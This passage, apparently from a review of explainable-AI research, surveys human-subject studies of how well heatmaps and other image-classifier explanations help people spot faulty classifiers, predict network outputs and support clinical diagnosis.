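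## What people can do with the pictures

Automatic scores don't account for the person using the heatmap. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM heatmap fitted the object and how confident people were in the network's prediction. Other researchers have also given people a task, such as finding a fault in a classifier, and measured how well they did it using the pictures.

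### Recognising the class and the better network

Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object and made a separate explanatory picture for each kind. They asked 43 online workers which of the two objects each picture showed. The test covered 90 combinations of photograph and class, with four methods. The workers were right for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM pictures and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation pictures. They were right for 53.33% of the DeconvNet pictures, and for 61.23% when those pictures were multiplied by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Guessing would be right half the time, so guided backpropagation gave the workers no useful information about the class.

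A second study asked 54 workers to compare two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet. They saw only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so only the explanations differed. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so the workers identified the better network with both methods. But guided backpropagation shows little about why a network chose a class, so they may simply have preferred the tidier pictures, which in this case came from the better network. In Draelos and Carin's study, workers preferred Grad-CAM's heatmaps to more accurate ones.

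### Finding a bad habit

LIME's inventors deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier had got two of the ten wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

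| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but no comparison group looked at the same photographs twice without them. The fault was also unusually easy to spot, because the classifier used little except the background and both of its mistakes suggested that it was relying on snow.

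In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to find a fault that had not been planted deliberately. The classifier was of an older type, based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. For a photograph of a horse, most of the relevance fell on a source tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 images, carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

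The team then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A deep network trained for the same task had the tag removed from its images too, but its output hardly changed and its heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, so the fault belonged to the older classifier. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) repeated the experiment with a VGG-16 and reports that this network did rely on the watermark, which had high relevance even in a deliberately cautious version of the LRP heatmap. That is weaker evidence than cutting out the tag, because Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight a watermark whether or not it is a useful clue.

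Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search. Their method, SpRAy, makes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps, so a person needs to inspect only the groups. The horse heatmaps fell into four groups: a horse with a rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The aeroplane heatmaps showed that the deep network was using the padding, the strips added to make a photograph square. These strips were mostly plain blue around aeroplanes, and changing them strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the network's use of padding when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

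In the third well-known case, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the final test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the team added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%. In their examples, the new network's heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The improvement confirms that the training data were the problem. Counting the men and women in the misclassified images might also have revealed this, so the case doesn't show that the heatmaps were necessary.

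### When nobody suspects the fault

In these cases, either the researchers had planted the fault or experts were looking for one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend it for sale. These are the median ratings:

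| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers clearly rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels, but they overwhelmingly gave its predictions as the reason, not the heatmaps. They were less sure about the classifier that relied on the background. Most said its heatmaps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it.

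Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the effect of warning people about the misleading signals a dog-breed classifier might be using. One group received the warning and the other did not. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV concept scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. They answered on the same five-point scale, and the table again gives medians.

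| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the flawed classifier's rating from 4 to 3, which means people doubted the classifier but did not reject it. The influential training images made people equally doubtful about the sound classifier. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the flawed one. A warning also seems to matter for other methods. Participants in Achtibat and colleagues' study did well with concept relevance propagation, but they knew they were looking for the effect of a black border.

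The 2022 paper also explains why heatmaps are a poor way to search for an unknown fault. Some of its networks estimated age from hand X-rays, and a subset of these had learned to use a hospital tag that the researchers had added to the images of children who had not reached puberty. An engineer who checks only X-rays without the tag will never see it highlighted, and in X-rays with the tag, a heatmap can highlight it even if the network doesn't use it. The researchers compared heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Depending on the method, similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for hand X-ray networks that used the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for those that didn't. When the misleading signal was a blurred background, no heatmap method revealed it reliably.

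*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation when the misleading signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. But even if a program can measure a difference between explanations, an engineer may not notice or understand it.

### Judging and predicting the network's answers

The *HIVE* project ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, the workers saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct, then the one they thought the network had chosen. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes so that the workers had to use the explanations. These are the results for Grad-CAM on photographs of birds and on ImageNet:

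| Result | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Found the correct class when the network was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Found the correct class when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Found the network's choice when it was right | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Found the network's choice when it was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

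Chance is 50% in the first two rows and 25% in the others. The heatmaps gave the workers some information about the network's choice, but very little about whether it was wrong. This is partly expected, because a faithful heatmap shows the evidence for the network's answer even when that answer is wrong.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage people to trust wrong predictions. However, their participants always saw an explanation, so the study can't show how many would have believed the predictions without one. Participants did value the explanations more than their results justified. On average, they wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

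Other studies of heatmaps have had similarly modest results. According to the 2020 debugging paper, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of a classifier but did little to help them predict its output for new images. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in which heatmaps worked no better than showing people the most similar training images. This comparison is demanding but useful, because similar images are easy to understand and require no heatmap.

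### Synthesised images or photographs

Real photographs have also done well against synthesised images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images that excited a feature map in Inception V1 strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. Some references were synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and others were ordinary photographs.

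In the main experiment, ten participants were 82% accurate with synthesised images and 92% accurate with photographs. Without reference images, accuracy was close to the chance level of 50%. People answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident when they were right. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and others. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

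The task was fairly easy because one new photograph excited the feature map very strongly and the other very weakly. A person who had noticed only that a unit responded to pictures of dogs could have answered correctly without knowing which part of the dog mattered. Synthesised images are supposed to be better at isolating that part. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 online workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered a different square in each. Covering one square lowered the unit's activation as much as possible, and covering the other lowered it as little as possible. The workers had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

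Workers were right 67% of the time with synthesised images and 60% with no reference images. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch all gave 66% to 67%. The synthesised images helped a little, but they were no better than photographs even on the task that should have suited them best. Photographs also no longer had the advantage they showed in the first study. Workers did better than chance even without references, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter more.

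These studies used an older method of synthesis. Görgün and colleagues tested their newer method, VITAL, with 58 participants, who rated how well an image matched a word, rated how well it matched photographs that excited the same hidden unit, and described it in their own words. VITAL's images received about ten times as many high ratings as those from other methods in both rating tasks, and participants' descriptions of them were much closer to the correct class. The images are clearly easier to recognise, but recognising an image is less demanding than predicting how a unit will respond when part of a photograph disappears.

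### Use by doctors

Early clinical comparisons tested whether heatmaps pointed to the right place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating abnormalities. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, which is consistent with its coarse grid.

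Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, made a similar comparison for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Costa da Silva compared heatmaps with existing outlines of tumour tissue on 2,847 small image patches, and measured how far the tumour probability fell as a program removed the highest-ranked pixels. No pathologist used the heatmaps. The first column below gives the heatmaps' overlap with the outlines for EfficientNetB3, the most accurate of three networks, and the second gives the average fall in probability for all three.

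| Method | Overlap with outlines | Fall in probability | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |

Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine work and SHAP for cases where faithfulness matters most. A slide can contain 10,000 to 50,000 patches, so the slower version of LIME would need at least 87 hours on one graphics card. LIME also gave weak explanations for patches that were tumour throughout, because covering one region leaves similar evidence visible elsewhere. The three-pixel test function has the same problem of duplicate evidence.

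The overlap scores included only patches that the network had correctly identified as tumour, so they can't show whether a heatmap would alert a pathologist to the network's mistakes, which is when help would matter most. More accurate networks had heatmaps that overlapped more with the outlines, which Costa da Silva takes as indirect evidence that these networks had learned relevant features. But the comparison involved only three networks, which could differ in other ways.

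Some clinical research has focused on what doctors think of the explanations. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, 2025) examines acceptance in Gleason grading, the assessment of how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology* (Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues) adapts LIME to make its heatmaps easier for pathologists to understand. According to Costa da Silva, this version uses the outlines of cell nuclei, and specialists found it easier to understand than standard LIME.

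Acceptance and understanding may affect whether doctors use a system, but neither shows that they diagnose more accurately or know when to overrule it. Studies of complete products don't settle this either. For example, the detection rate of the mammography software that Lehnen and colleagues tested doesn't show what its marks alone add to a radiologist's judgement. Costa da Silva calls for a randomised study that measures pathologists' accuracy, confidence, decision time and mental effort with and without explanations.
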